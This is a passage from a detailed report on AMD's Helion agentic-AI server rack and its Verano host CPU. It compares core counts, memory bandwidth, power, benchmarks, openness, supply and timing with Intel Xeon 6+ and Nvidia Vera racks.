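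Verano's memory therefore suits inference better than it suits sandboxes. If a host CPU crashes, its GPUs stop working for a while. The system can rebuild the lost KV caches, but not the files an agent has changed in a sandbox.

### 72 cores or 192?

Mujtaba reported that AMD's July slide listed 72 cores, a clock speed of 5 gigahertz and a connection to GPUs at 112 gigabits per second. On the day of the keynote, *AMD prezentuje procesory EPYC Verano dla AI* (Wedelek, 2026) gave a maximum of 192 Zen 6 cores. 박 noticed the conflict a day later and wrote that the final configuration still needed confirmation.

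Slides that AMD released in November resolve the discrepancy by showing two versions of the chip. TecStudio's *AMD EPYC Verano terá até 192 núcleos e memória LPDDR5X* (2026) explains that Verano has up to six working core chiplets. Six chiplets give 72 cores if each has 12 standard Zen 6 cores, or 192 if each has 32 of the smaller Zen 6c cores. Wedelek's number was right, but it refers to the Zen 6c version. AMD either added that version after July or left it off the earlier slide.

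The package also has two "mechanical" chiplets, which do no computing and probably just give the cooler a level surface. xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 "Venice" to 256 Cores* reports that the 256-core Venice has eight chiplets with 32 Zen 6c cores each. Verano looks like a Venice with six of those eight core chiplets and different parts for memory and connections. In July, xpu.pub still thought AMD might be designing a single large piece of silicon. ServerNews instead describes two input/output chiplets, each connected to two six-channel memory controllers.

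| | Verano, 72 cores | Verano, 192 cores | Venice, 256 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core design | Zen 6 | Zen 6c | Zen 6c |
| Threads | 144 | 384 | 512 |
| Shared (L3) cache | 288 MB | 768 MB | 1,024 MB |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 0.8 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Bandwidth per core | 11.4 GB/s | 4.3 GB/s | 6.4 GB/s |

The November slides also raise the top clock speed of the 72-core version to 5.3 gigahertz, compared with 4.1 gigahertz for the 192-core version, so a single core can run up to 29% faster in the smaller chip. Chips usually run below their top speed when every core is busy.

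### Which socket?

A socket is the connector that holds a processor on its circuit board, and a chip made for one socket won't fit another. Reports before November disagreed about which socket Verano would use. Mujtaba reported SP8, the smaller of Venice's two sockets. Wedelek did too, but that report repeats so many of the same details that it may not be independent. The other name, SB1, came from the cooler maker Dynatron, which had listed a cooler for a socket of that name, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *AMD Verano* (2026). *AMD's EPYC Verano AI host CPU* (Shilov, 2026) also reported SB1 a few days before the summit.

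The November slides show that Verano uses SB1 rather than SP8. SP8 was always hard to reconcile with Verano's specifications. According to xpu.pub, an SP8 chip has eight DDR5 channels and 128 PCIe lanes. Verano has 24 LPDDR5X channels and 96 PCIe lanes, so its connections to the board would be quite different. AMD (2026) also listed the LP and SP8 chips as separate families in July. According to TecStudio, the SB1 platform limits the processor to 500 watts.

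Helion's largest processors use a third socket, SP7, so a manufacturer couldn't put Verano chips into servers built for those processors and would have to design new servers.

### Feeding the GPUs

AMD calls Verano a CPU for "AI host nodes", the servers that contain GPUs. A host CPU turns incoming text into tokens, sets the order in which the GPUs process requests, and sends the GPUs instructions. Some of this work has to happen one step at a time on one core, so adding cores doesn't speed up that part.

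Suppose the GPUs take 20 milliseconds to produce the next token for every active conversation, and the host then needs 2 milliseconds at 4.1 gigahertz to prepare the next step. At 5.3 gigahertz, the host would need about 1.5 milliseconds, and the GPUs would produce 2% more tokens. If faster GPUs took only 5 milliseconds, the same increase in host speed would give 7% more tokens. Good software can avoid much of this delay by preparing the next step while the GPUs are still working. Still, host speed tends to matter more as GPUs get faster with each generation.

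The host also moves data in and out of GPU memory. Verano can do this over xGMI, AMD's own link, at up to 112 gigabits per second per lane, compared with 64 for PCIe 6. AMD hasn't published the number of lanes per GPU. With 16 lanes, a GPU could receive 224 gigabytes per second and load the 11-gigabyte KV cache of a long coding session in about 50 milliseconds. A 100-gigabit network connection would take 880 milliseconds. Verano's 1.5 terabytes of memory could hold about 136 caches of that size, so while an agent waits several minutes for a tool to finish, its cache could be moved off the GPU to free space and reloaded quickly afterward.

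Memory bandwidth could limit these transfers. Four GPUs loading caches at full speed would need 896 gigabytes per second, slightly more than Verano's memory can supply. A 96-core Venice, which AMD also offers as a host, has twice Verano's memory bandwidth, or about 17 gigabytes per second per core. Verano's advantages over Venice are its link to the GPUs and its smaller, more efficient memory.

### Will Verano go into Helion?

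AMD has not announced a Helion configuration with Verano. But TecStudio and ServerNews, in their accounts of the November slides, both mention Helion as an example of the AI servers that work with Verano's platform.

The name Helion may be a mistake for Helios here. In July, AMD used the term "AI host node" for the CPUs that feed GPUs in racks like Helios, but Helion has no GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *AMD splits Zen 7 into three EPYC families for 2028* also puts Verano in Helios 500, a rack planned for 2027 with AMD's next-generation Instinct MI500 GPUs, and Fierce Network gives the same pairing. In 2025, before Helion, TechRadar's *Here is a glimpse of the absurdly powerful AI rack* described Verano as part of a 2027 rack with 144 MI500 GPUs. If the slide does name Helion, it shows that Verano and Helion are compatible, but not that AMD plans to sell them together.

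Verano would be an odd choice for the CPU-only rack. With 128 of the 192-core chips, the rack would have 24,576 cores, a quarter fewer than with the largest Venice, and half the memory bandwidth. It would probably need more power per core as well. AMD bases its estimate of agents per watt on a 256-core Venice at 400 watts, or 1.6 watts per core, while a 192-core Verano at its platform's limit would use 2.6. (The 400-watt setting is also well below the 670 watts estimated earlier from the previous generation, so a full Helion rack may need less than 120 kilowatts.)

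The all-in-one rack's MI350P GPUs connect over PCIe and couldn't use the fast xGMI link, so Verano would make more sense in a later version with different GPUs. The first Helion racks will probably also arrive too early to include Verano. AMD plans to launch the processor in 2027, in the second half of the year according to xpu.pub and ServerNews. AMD set November 2026 for the first Helion configurations, though Tom's Hardware reports that the design ships in 2027.

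Verano could still affect how many customers need Helion, because it will determine how many spare cores the next GPU racks have. If Helios 500 keeps four GPUs per CPU and half of each CPU's cores are free to run tools, the 72-core version could support about 41 coding agents or 10 retrieval agents per GPU at the rates Choi and colleagues measured. The 192-core version could support about 109 coding agents or 28 retrieval agents. In the earlier example, one of today's Helios GPUs had room for 43 conversations, and the MI500 will probably have room for more.

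A customer with 72-core hosts would therefore have almost no cores to spare for bursts of coding work and far too few for document retrieval, so it would have a good reason to put a Helion rack next to its GPUs. With 192-core hosts, coding agents could probably run their tools inside the GPU rack, though the host would be slower. AMD hasn't said which version Helios 500 will use.

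## How does Helion compare with what Intel and Nvidia offer?

Helion's two direct competitors are a group of Intel racks with more cores per cabinet and an Nvidia rack with fewer but faster cores. Intel and Nvidia had both launched the processors months before the October 2026 summit, and presented rack designs for them there.

### The summit announcements

On 12 October, Intel introduced Xeon racks developed with partners. Some configurations have more than 46,000 cores and a total power of 133.45 kilowatts. Martin lists Asus, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the makers, and many of the racks follow ORv3. Intel also gave new details of its D-series, an inference GPU it had already described under the code name Crescent Island.

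Nvidia contributed designs for the racks and compute trays of Vera Rubin, its rival to Helios, to OCP the same day, according to Gibson (2026), in *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories*. It also presented a design specification for a rack that contains only its Vera CPUs and runs agents' tools and sandboxes. Both build on MGX, Nvidia's open rack architecture. The new version, MGX 1.2, supports racks of up to 250 kilowatts and has a liquid-cooled busbar for 5,000 amperes. (At 50 volts, the level Helios uses, 5,000 amperes is exactly 250 kilowatts.)

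### Nvidia's Vera CPU rack

Nvidia launched Vera in March 2026. Each chip has 88 Arm cores of Nvidia's design, called Olympus, and each core runs two threads. The liquid-cooled Vera rack holds up to 256 chips, or 22,528 cores.

Nvidia's product page lists more than 22,500 simultaneous sandboxes for the Vera rack, or one per core. Helion would have 32,768 by the same count. If agents shared the cores perfectly, the Vera rack could run the tools of about 102,000 coding agents at the rate Choi and colleagues measured. Nvidia's figure is therefore low for coding, but about right for document retrieval.

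TechSpot reported that the rack has up to 400 terabytes of LPDDR5-class memory, or about 18 gigabytes per core. That is slightly more than in the largest Helion memory configuration considered earlier. If each agent reserved 12 gigabytes, the rack could hold about 33,000 agents, so cores and memory are fairly well balanced. But AMD's warning about error handling in Verano's memory also applies here, because Vera uses the same kind of module.

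Nvidia uses Vera both in this rack and as the host CPU in its GPU racks, while AMD recommends different processors for the two jobs. A single chip is easier to stock and test, but an operator that mainly wants many cheap sandboxes pays for fast cores and memory bandwidth that the sandboxes may not need.

On 16 November, Nvidia announced a second Vera rack, for scientific computing. It has about 300 terabytes of memory and 192 CPUs, with eight CPUs in each tray. Each tray is one rack unit high. If the agent rack uses similar trays, its 256 CPUs would take up 32 rack units.

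### Intel's Xeon racks

In April, Intel (2026) and the chip company SambaNova announced a design for AI agents in which GPUs process the prompt, SambaNova's chips generate the reply, and Xeon 6 CPUs host the system and carry out the agent's actions. In June, Intel launched the Xeon 6+, which has up to 288 "efficient" cores that are smaller and simpler than Intel's performance cores. Intel's *Performance Index* lists the 288-core model at 450 watts, without hyper-threading, so each core runs only one thread.

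In product slides from October, Intel recommends efficient cores for running large numbers of sandboxes, and performance cores for coordinating agents and running small models. AMD divides work between its dense and fast chips in much the same way. Intel's next server processor, Diamond Rapids, is due in 2027. Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, reported that it appeared at two partners' booths at a supercomputing show in November, and that one booth had a working server.

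Futurum Group's *Intel’s COMPUTEX Keynote Reframes an Iconic Company as a Silicon-to-Systems AI Lab* describes Intel's reference rack designs, called "Rackscale Blueprints", which Foxconn integrates and for which SambaNova supplies accelerators. One liquid-cooled CPU rack has 36,864 cores in 32 units and needs roughly 100 kilowatts. That works out to 128 processors, or four per unit, the same density that seemed most likely for Helion. The October racks need more processors, about 160, to reach 46,000 cores.

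NAND Research's *AMD Launches Helios Rack-Scale Platform, MI400 Series and Strong Partnerships* (2026) notes that Intel will have no rack comparable to Helios or Nvidia's NVL72 before mid-2027. This applies only to large GPU racks, so it doesn't conflict with the CPU designs.

### The three racks side by side

The table shows the largest CPU-only version of each. A blank means that no figure is available.

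| | AMD Helion | Intel Xeon 6+ racks | Nvidia Vera CPU rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 32,768 | Over 46,000 | 22,528 |
| Threads | 65,536 | Over 46,000 | 45,056 |
| Memory type | DDR5 | DDR5 | LPDDR5X |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 210 TB/s | | About 300 TB/s |
| Power | About 120 kW, per EconoTimes | 133.45 kW | |
| Rack format | Open Rack, 21-inch | ORv3 in many cases | MGX |
| Openness | AMD plans to give OCP the specification | Partners' designs, many to an OCP standard | Specification extends MGX, which is part of OCP |
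| Availability | First configurations planned for November 2026; Tom's Hardware gives 2027 | Processors launched in June 2026 | Vera systems coming from Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro |

Intel's rack has more cores per kilowatt than Helion (about 345 versus about 273), but Helion has more threads per kilowatt (546). To match Helion's output per kilowatt, a Xeon 6+ core would have to do at least 79% as much work as a Venice core running two threads.

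### Does AMD fit twice as many cores into a rack as Nvidia?

At the July launch, AMD argued that its 256-core chip allows more than twice as many cores per rack as Vera-based servers with the same power. The calculation is in AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026), which assumes a rack with 100 kilowatts and servers with two processors each:

1. A Venice server has 2.9 times as many cores as a Vera server (256 ÷ 88).
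2. It needs 1.41 times as much power, so the rack can supply only 0.71 times as many servers.
3. The rack therefore has about 2.9 × 0.71 = 2.06 times as many cores. AMD gives 2.08, probably because it rounded later.

AMD estimated the servers' power from the chips' ratings and from assumptions about the other components. The result depends on the power settings, since NAND Research gives Vera a range of 250 to 450 watts. The following table adds an illustrative 150 watts per processor for memory, networking and everything else:

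| Venice setting | Vera setting | Venice cores per kW | Vera cores per kW | AMD's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 W | 450 W | 341 | 147 | 2.3 times |
| 600 W | 250 W | 341 | 220 | 1.6 times |
| 400 W | 250 W | 465 | 220 | 2.1 times |

AMD's claim is reasonable as a statement about cores and power, because it holds when Venice and Vera both run at high settings or both at low ones. It fails only when Venice runs at a high setting and Vera at a low one.

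But it doesn't describe the racks that the two companies are offering. Helion's 32,768 cores are only 1.45 times the 22,528 in Nvidia's rack, which holds twice as many processors. Helion would have twice as many cores per kilowatt only if the Vera rack drew about 170 kilowatts to Helion's 120, which MGX 1.2 allows. If the Vera rack also drew 120 kilowatts, the advantage would stay at 1.45 times. For an operator with plenty of power but little floor space, the advantage is 1.45 times in either case.

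AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) also compares Venice with Vera without a fixed power limit. It lists more than 36,000 Venice cores in a liquid-cooled rack against 22,500 for Vera, a ratio of 1.6, but acknowledges that sandboxes and cores "aren't directly equivalent".

The result also depends on which Intel chip AMD's model uses, which is the Xeon 6980P with 128 performance cores. Futurum Group's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* asks whether that is the wrong chip, because Intel's planned Xeon 6+ rack has 36,864 cores. The objection is fair, and a buyer who judges racks by cores per kilowatt should prefer Intel's rack to Helion.

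### Why core counts don't measure work

Cores differ in how much work they do each second. A large core can work on more instructions at once than a small one, run at a higher clock speed and hold more data in its cache.

Suppose that each sandbox runs the same software test on one core. The times below are made up, and the calculation ignores every other limit:

| Rack | Cores | Time per test | Tests per hour |
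|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 22,528 | 9 seconds | 9.0 million |
| AMD Helion | 32,768 | 12 seconds | 9.8 million |
| Intel Xeon 6+ | 46,080 | 18 seconds | 9.2 million |

Intel's rack has twice as many cores as Nvidia's Vera rack, but the two do almost the same amount of work. Only the Vera rack can finish every test within 10 seconds. If 20 seconds is acceptable, Intel's rack can run the most tests at once.

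Intel similarly wants buyers to compare racks by the number of agents each can run at a target response time. To measure this, an operator could add agents until, for example, 5% of tool calls took longer than the limit, then divide the number of agents by the rack's power. The result would depend on the agents used, but it would reflect the speed of the cores, the memory and the scheduling software. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center* notes that no standard end-to-end test of CPUs for agents exists yet.

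### How much faster is a Vera core?

AMD published two very different answers within seven weeks. In June, it estimated that a 100-kilowatt rack of Venice servers would do 3.3 times as much work as a rack of Vera servers. This is the geometric mean of six results:

| Workload | Venice rack, with Vera = 1 |
|---|---|
| General integer programs (SPECrate) | 2.40 |
| Redis, a key-value store | 3.10 |
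| Web serving | 3.30 |
| Memcached, an in-memory cache | 3.47 |
| Business software in Java | 3.76 |
| Relational databases | 4.05 |

AMD hadn't tested Vera, as Overclock3D's *AMD claims huge CPU advantage over Nvidia's "Vera" chips* stresses. It estimated Vera's performance by multiplying all the results from Nvidia's older Grace chip by 1.63, the average improvement in a set of tests by the hardware site Phoronix. But a new chip rarely speeds up every program equally. If Vera were 2.2 times as fast as Grace at web serving, for instance, AMD's advantage there would fall from 3.3 times to about 2.4 times. The six workloads also represent the services around agents, such as databases, rather than the sandboxes that would fill a CPU-only rack.

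The June estimates are hard to reconcile. AMD's SPECrate figure implies that one 256-core Venice does about 3.4 times as much work as one Vera (2.40 ÷ 0.71), or 16% more per core. In the same document, the 96-core Venice does only 11% more per core than Vera. The 256-core chip should be slower per core than the 96-core one, because more cores share the same power and memory.

In July, AMD lowered the figure. GamesBeat's *AMD answers Nvidia’s Vera Rubin with AMD Helios AI platform* reports a claim of 2.2 times Vera's throughput for a 256-core Venice at 600 watts, against Vera at 450. Nvidia had published Vera's full specifications the day before AMD's event, so AMD may have had better information by then. The change has a large effect on the comparison between full racks, with 128 Venice chips in one and 256 Veras in the other:

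| AMD's estimate | One Venice compared with one Vera | One core compared with one core | Full Helion compared with full Vera rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| June (SPECrate) | 3.4 times | 1.16 times | 1.7 times |
| July | 2.2 times | 0.76 times | 1.1 times |

According to AMD's own July figure, a Helion rack would do only about 10% more work than Nvidia's rack despite having 45% more cores. That would make a Vera core about 32% faster than a Venice core when both chips are busy. This is close to the 30% difference in the earlier comparison of many moderate cores with fewer fast ones, where the chip with faster cores shortened an agent's whole task by about 9%.

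Nvidia's own tests also suggest that the June estimate was too generous to AMD. NAND Research reports that Nvidia claims a slight lead in SPECrate over a server with two 128-core EPYC 9755 chips. AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965 has 1.5 times as many cores as the 9755, of the same generation, so if Nvidia used two Veras, the 9965 should be at most about 1.5 times as fast as Vera. AMD's June model implies that it is 1.9 times as fast.

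### What have independent tests found?

Phoronix found Vera faster than Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC in most workloads and called it the most capable Arm processor it had tested, according to TechSpot. But the tests took place at Nvidia's headquarters, under restrictions Nvidia set. A company can make its chip look better by limiting which programs reviewers run.

On 30 October, Tom's Hardware published tests comparing Vera with Intel's Granite Rapids-AP (the family that includes the 6980P) and AMD's previous EPYC generation, Turin. Vera had the best Python results and by far the highest memory bandwidth. The Python results are more relevant to sandboxes than the bandwidth is.

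Neither set of tests is enough to choose between the racks. Tom's Hardware's comparison leaves out Intel's Xeon 6+ and Venice, which AMD expects to be about 1.7 times as fast as the 192-core Turin. Vera's lead over Turin could disappear against Venice, particularly in work that spreads across all the cores. That is less likely for single Python programs, because much of Venice's improvement comes from having a third more cores.

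NAND Research notes that every headline benchmark at AMD's July launch came from AMD's own labs. Nvidia's November claim of twice the energy efficiency of x86 CPUs also warrants caution, because it comes from Nvidia's own tests and concerns scientific work.

### How would Nvidia and AMD answer each other?

Nvidia's main answer to AMD's core count is that faster cores reduce the time agents spend waiting. This matters most in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts. Thousands of attempts can run side by side, and the next training step may have to wait for the slowest one. A faster core finishes that attempt sooner, which extra cores can't do.

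AMD also sells fast cores, but not in the processor that gives Helion its advertised core density. In July, it claimed that a 96-core Venice has 1.2 times Vera's performance per core. With 128 of these chips, a Helion rack would have 12,288 cores and do about two-thirds as much work as a full Vera rack. The 96-core chip makes more sense as a host for GPUs than in a CPU rack.

Nvidia compares better on memory bandwidth. Each Vera core gets about 13.6 gigabytes per second, compared with 6.4 for each core in the largest Venice. The whole Vera rack also has about 1.5 times Helion's bandwidth. This could matter more than the number of cores for agents that search large document collections, but most coding tools would gain much less.

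Intel has the same software advantage as AMD for older business systems that run on x86. Nvidia's Vera does work with the major Linux distributions and common compilers, according to Nvidia's datasheet. CUDA, Nvidia's best-known software advantage, is a set of tools for programming GPUs, so it makes no difference in a rack without them.

### GPU cards for ordinary companies

Helion's all-in-one rack competes with ordinary servers that contain Intel or Nvidia cards. Intel's D-series fits a standard PCIe slot and needs only air cooling, like AMD's MI350P. In October, it was still at the stage of samples for customers. Martin compares it with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which comes in the same format:

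| | AMD MI350P | Intel D-series | Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 144 GB | 480 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s | About 1.5 TB/s |
| Peak speed, FP8 | 2.3 petaflops | 1.3 petaflops | 2 petaflops |
| Maximum power | 600 W | 350 W | 600 W |

One Intel card could hold the eight-bit version of Qwen3.5-122B and still have 358 gigabytes left, enough for 71 conversations at the 5 gigabytes each assumed earlier. Two MI350P cards have room for 33. But if all the conversations were active, each card would read nearly all of its memory for every new token. That takes the Intel card about 320 milliseconds and each AMD card about 36, so each conversation would get at most about 3 tokens per second from the Intel card and 28 from the two AMD cards.

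Agents that are waiting for tools don't need this bandwidth, though their conversations still take up memory. Intel's card therefore suits agents that pause often or work overnight. The MI350P is better when employees are waiting for an answer. The two cards are about equally efficient at FP8 arithmetic, with roughly 3.8 teraflops per watt for the MI350P and 3.7 for Intel's card.

### Which design is the most open?

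Nvidia was ahead of AMD in October because it had already given OCP its rack and tray designs, while AMD was still planning to contribute Helion's specification. Tray designs help manufacturers because they cover the space inside the server, including the cooling and power connections. Nvidia also released open-source software for configuring network switches, testing clusters and managing racks. Intel relies more on its partners, whose racks often follow OCP's existing standard.

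As with Helion, anyone who builds Nvidia's or Intel's rack still has to buy that company's processors. But customers who choose x86 can buy from either AMD or Intel and can move most programs from a Helion rack to a Xeon rack unchanged, while only Nvidia makes Vera.

IT之家's *OCP峰会：英伟达开放Vera Rubin架构助力全球AI工厂* (2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Meta published version 0.7 of an Open Data Center Specification, which aims for common power, cooling and floor layouts. If operators adopt it, a data center hall designed for one company's racks could later take another's with less rebuilding. MGX 1.2 also accepts 19-inch equipment, so a customer could put older servers in the same cabinet as Nvidia's trays.

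## Who will build Helion racks, and when can customers get them?

AMD won't sell Helion racks itself. It calls Helios "a reference design, not a product for sale", and the same is true of Helion. Customers therefore have to wait for a manufacturer to finish its design and obtain the processors and memory. By early December 2026, HPE had made the most specific public commitment but had given no date or price.

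### November 2026 or 2027?

In October, AMD said it was still developing the configurations with partners and planned to have them available in November 2026. On the same day, Tom's Hardware reported that the design would ship in 2027. On 3 November, Lisa Su told financial analysts that the first systems would ship "this quarter", which means by the end of December (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*).

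These dates may describe different events. A configuration can be "available" once a manufacturer takes orders for it, and the first shipment may be a few racks for one large customer. Su's date is the best guide to the first systems, because it is the most recent and AMD knows which manufacturers have received its processors. Most customers are more likely to get racks in 2027.

Waiting times for processors suggest similar timing. A 29 September headline, listed beside 李's article on Helion, gave the wait for CPUs as 25 to 30 weeks. If that wait applies to Venice, a manufacturer that ordered its chips the day AMD announced Helion would receive them between early April and early May 2027. Manufacturers that reserved chips earlier could ship sooner.

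Helios took longer than that. AMD was releasing its design to manufacturers in October 2025, and the first large customers had racks running in the third quarter of 2026. HPE was only "becoming one of the first OEMs to ship Helios" in December 2026, 14 months after the design's release. At that pace, HPE's Helion rack would ship in December 2027. Helion should be quicker because its CPU-only version needs no new GPUs or fast links between them, and AMD began selling Venice chips in the third quarter of 2026.

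| Stage | What it tells a buyer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published configuration | What the design allows | AMD published two examples in October |
| Certified model | A particular rack has passed someone's tests | EconoTimes reports more than ten, without naming any |
| Order | A customer has agreed to buy | None public |
| Delivery | A customer has the rack | AMD expected the first shipments by the end of December; none confirmed in public |

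### A bigger rack than in October

Su also told analysts that the CPU-only rack can hold up to 144 Venice processors, with nearly 74,000 threads. With 256-core chips, that is 36,864 cores, 12.5% more than the 32,768 AMD announced three weeks earlier, in October. AMD may have raised the limit, but it seems more likely that the October figure described one example and not the largest possible rack, because AMD had already cited more than 36,000 Venice cores per liquid-cooled rack in a comparison with Nvidia's Vera.

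The new maximum equals the core count of Intel's 32-unit liquid-cooled Xeon rack, though Intel's October racks have more cores. If the reported 120 kilowatts has to supply all 144 processors, the new maximum also cuts the power available to each from about 940 watts to 830.

### Who has certified the ten models?

EconoTimes reported on 12 November that the Helion range has more than ten certified rack models. The article doesn't name the manufacturers or the body that certified the racks, and it cites no statement from AMD. There is no public list of the models to check the count against.

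Ten certified models is plausible, since five manufacturers could reach that number by each offering one air-cooled and one liquid-cooled rack, even without GPU versions. But three weeks later HPE and AMD were still describing their Helion rack as joint work, which would be a little odd if HPE already had a certified model. Perhaps the certificates cover prototypes, or the certified models come from other companies.

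"Certified" could also mean several things. AMD might have checked that the rack follows AMD's blueprint, or a software supplier might have confirmed that its programs run on the rack. Neither check would show how many agents the rack can handle. A buyer should ask the manufacturer which configuration was tested, and at what power.

### What have the manufacturers promised?

In October, AMD published statements of support from companies including Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo, according to Thomas. 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, AI 에이전트용 서버 랙 공개…CPU·GPU 필요에 따라 조합* that Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and Hon Hai (Foxconn) said they planned to support the design. Su said in November that every major server OEM and ODM plans to offer Helion.

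A manufacturer risks little by announcing a plan to offer a rack. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro are also preparing systems with Nvidia's Vera, and Foxconn integrates Intel's CPU racks, so none of them has to rely on AMD's design, and they can wait to see which rack customers ask for. Cisco, Dell and Lenovo have said they plan to offer Helion racks but haven't yet publicly committed to a named model, a date or a price.

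HPE went a step further in December, when it and AMD announced that they were "collaborating on the new AMD Helion Agentic AI Rack from HPE", according to Gibson (2026), in *AMD, HP partner on AI deployment, enterprise modernisation*. Their description of the rack adds almost nothing to the one AMD gave in October. The announcement is much more specific about Helios, for which HPE is preparing one of its storage systems and developing a liquid-cooled reference design with AMD and Schneider Electric.

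LeMagIT's *Serveurs : HPE mise sur AMD pour contrer Dell associé à Nvidia* (2026) describes HPE as already assembling and selling both Helios and Helion, as alternatives to the racks Dell builds with Nvidia's technology. HPE might want Helion because it competes with Dell for the same customers. The companies' own wording about their progress is more cautious and more reliable.

Manufacturers have made firmer commitments to the processor. AMD's partners have committed to more than 240 server designs for Venice, 20% more than for the previous generation, Turin. These include four new HPE ProLiant servers with AMD processors. A company can run agents on such servers without a Helion rack, but it then has to plan the power, cooling and network itself.

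### Has AMD given the design to OCP?

In October, Gibson reported that AMD planned to contribute the Helion specification to OCP "for further development and adoption". As of early December, there was no public sign that AMD had done so.

A contributed rack specification normally covers dimensions, connectors, and limits for power and cooling. Contributors also license the rights needed to build to it. Some also provide drawings or circuit-board files, which save a manufacturer much more work. AMD has promised "the AMD Helion specification", which could mean a short document about the cabinet or a full set of tray designs. Nvidia has already contributed designs for both its racks and its trays, so readers can compare AMD's contribution with those.

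The processors and GPUs will remain AMD's own in either case. AMD hasn't said whether the specification will include the token router.

The delay in publishing the specification doesn't have to hold up the first racks, because AMD can give the design directly to HPE and its other partners. It matters more to smaller manufacturers outside that group, which would have to ask AMD for access until the specification is published. Publication would also let customers check how much of one maker's rack would fit with another's, and see whether Helion follows version 3 or version 4 of Open Rack.

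### What could limit supply?

AMD told analysts that it was working with suppliers to secure enough wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut), substrates, advanced packaging and memory. According to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会：数据中心营收近乎翻倍 明年收入占比将破80%* (2026), management acknowledged that demand exceeds supply. In Kovar's report, by contrast, when an analyst asked whether AMD could sell more if it had more components, Su described the work with suppliers and customers.

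A rack with 144 processors, each with eight core chiplets, needs 1,152 chiplets. If TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity runs short, AMD would have to redesign the chip for a different process before moving production to another company's factory.

Helion also competes with Helios for processors. A Helios rack has 18 CPUs, so the 144 in a full Helion rack would be enough for eight Helios racks. At the $5–5.5 million per Helios rack reported by Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, those eight would be worth $40–44 million. If Venice chips are scarce, AMD has a strong reason to supply Helios first. (The comparison is rough, because Helios can use Venice versions with fewer cores, which need less silicon.)

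AMD now forecasts that its server revenue will double in 2027. Three months earlier, it forecast growth of more than 70%. For the same 2026 revenue, the new forecast is at most 18% higher. Su attributed the change to larger customer plans and additional supply. Higher prices could also contribute, so the number of processors may rise by less. AMD's inventory had also reached $11.5 billion, mainly in preparation for data center sales. But customers who already have deployment plans with AMD will presumably take much of the new supply, so a company that first asks about Helion in 2027 may have to wait behind them.

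Memory could be just as hard to get. A full rack needs 2,304 modules to fill every memory channel, and each module has to be large enough for the agents the customer wants to run. A manufacturer might have all 144 processors and still be unable to ship the rack because it lacks memory. High-bandwidth memory is also in short supply, but that shortage affects only the all-in-one version.

AMD's MEXT software moves memory that an application isn't using to flash drives, predicts what the application will need next, and brings it back in advance. A rack with 2 gigabytes of memory per core could hold about 6,100 sandboxes if each needed 12 gigabytes. If MEXT could keep half of each sandbox's memory on flash without slowing it down, the same rack could hold twice as many. A wrong prediction makes the agent wait for the drive, so the gain depends on how predictable the work is. HPE plans to support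 MEXT on selected ProLiant servers, but the announcement doesn't include MEXT support for the Helion rack.

### How much will a rack cost?

Neither AMD nor any manufacturer has published a price for Helion. A rough estimate can still show which parts matter most. Using the made-up prices from earlier ($12,000 per processor, $10 per gigabyte of memory and $3,000 per network connection), a rack with 144 processors would cost:

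| Memory per core | Processors | Memory | Network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | $1.7 million | $0.7 million | $0.4 million | $2.9 million |
| 8 GB | $1.7 million | $2.9 million | $0.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 16 GB | $1.7 million | $5.9 million | $0.4 million | $8.1 million |

The totals leave out circuit boards, drives, the cabinet, cooling and the manufacturer's profit. Even without them, a CPU rack with 8 gigabytes of memory per core would cost about as much as a Helios with 72 GPUs reportedly does. A manufacturer also can't promise a price far in advance when the cost of memory may change before delivery.

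### How have customers and investors responded?

Helion has no publicly known customers. On the November call, Su named five customers for Helios, all of which had racks running (Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle), but none for Helion. This is weak evidence of low demand, because Helion was only three weeks old and hyperscalers often keep their orders private. Nobody outside AMD and its partners has publicly said what they would use Helion for or what they would pay.

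Demand for AMD's CPUs is much better documented. Server sales to cloud and enterprise customers more than doubled in the third quarter from a year earlier, and Su called agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". More than ten million people activated Meta's Muse agent in its first six weeks. But cloud providers met much of this demand with the older Turin chips. They were running agents at large scale before AMD announced Helion, so the rack has to improve on the servers they know how to install. Some are deploying Venice in the fourth quarter and plan to rent it out from early 2027, with or without Helion.

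The trade press focused mostly on the number of cores. Killian's headline gave the figure of 32,768, as did several others. Udinmwen's article called Helion a "monster new rack". The main reservations were about power, cooling and network demands.

AMD's shares rose about 8% in after-hours trading on 3 November as investors welcomed its results (박, 2026, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*). AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $17 billion, above the $16.2 billion the market expected. That would put it ahead of Intel for the first time, according to Dina (2026) in *AMD earnings*.

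Helion can account for little of that rise. At the made-up price of $12,000 per processor, AMD would earn about $1.7 million from the chips in each full CPU-only rack. Even if manufacturers bought the processors for 100 such racks in the fourth quarter, AMD would receive about $173 million, or 1% of its forecast revenue. Most of those processors might have gone into ordinary servers anyway, so strong EPYC sales in the next earnings report won't show whether customers want the rack.
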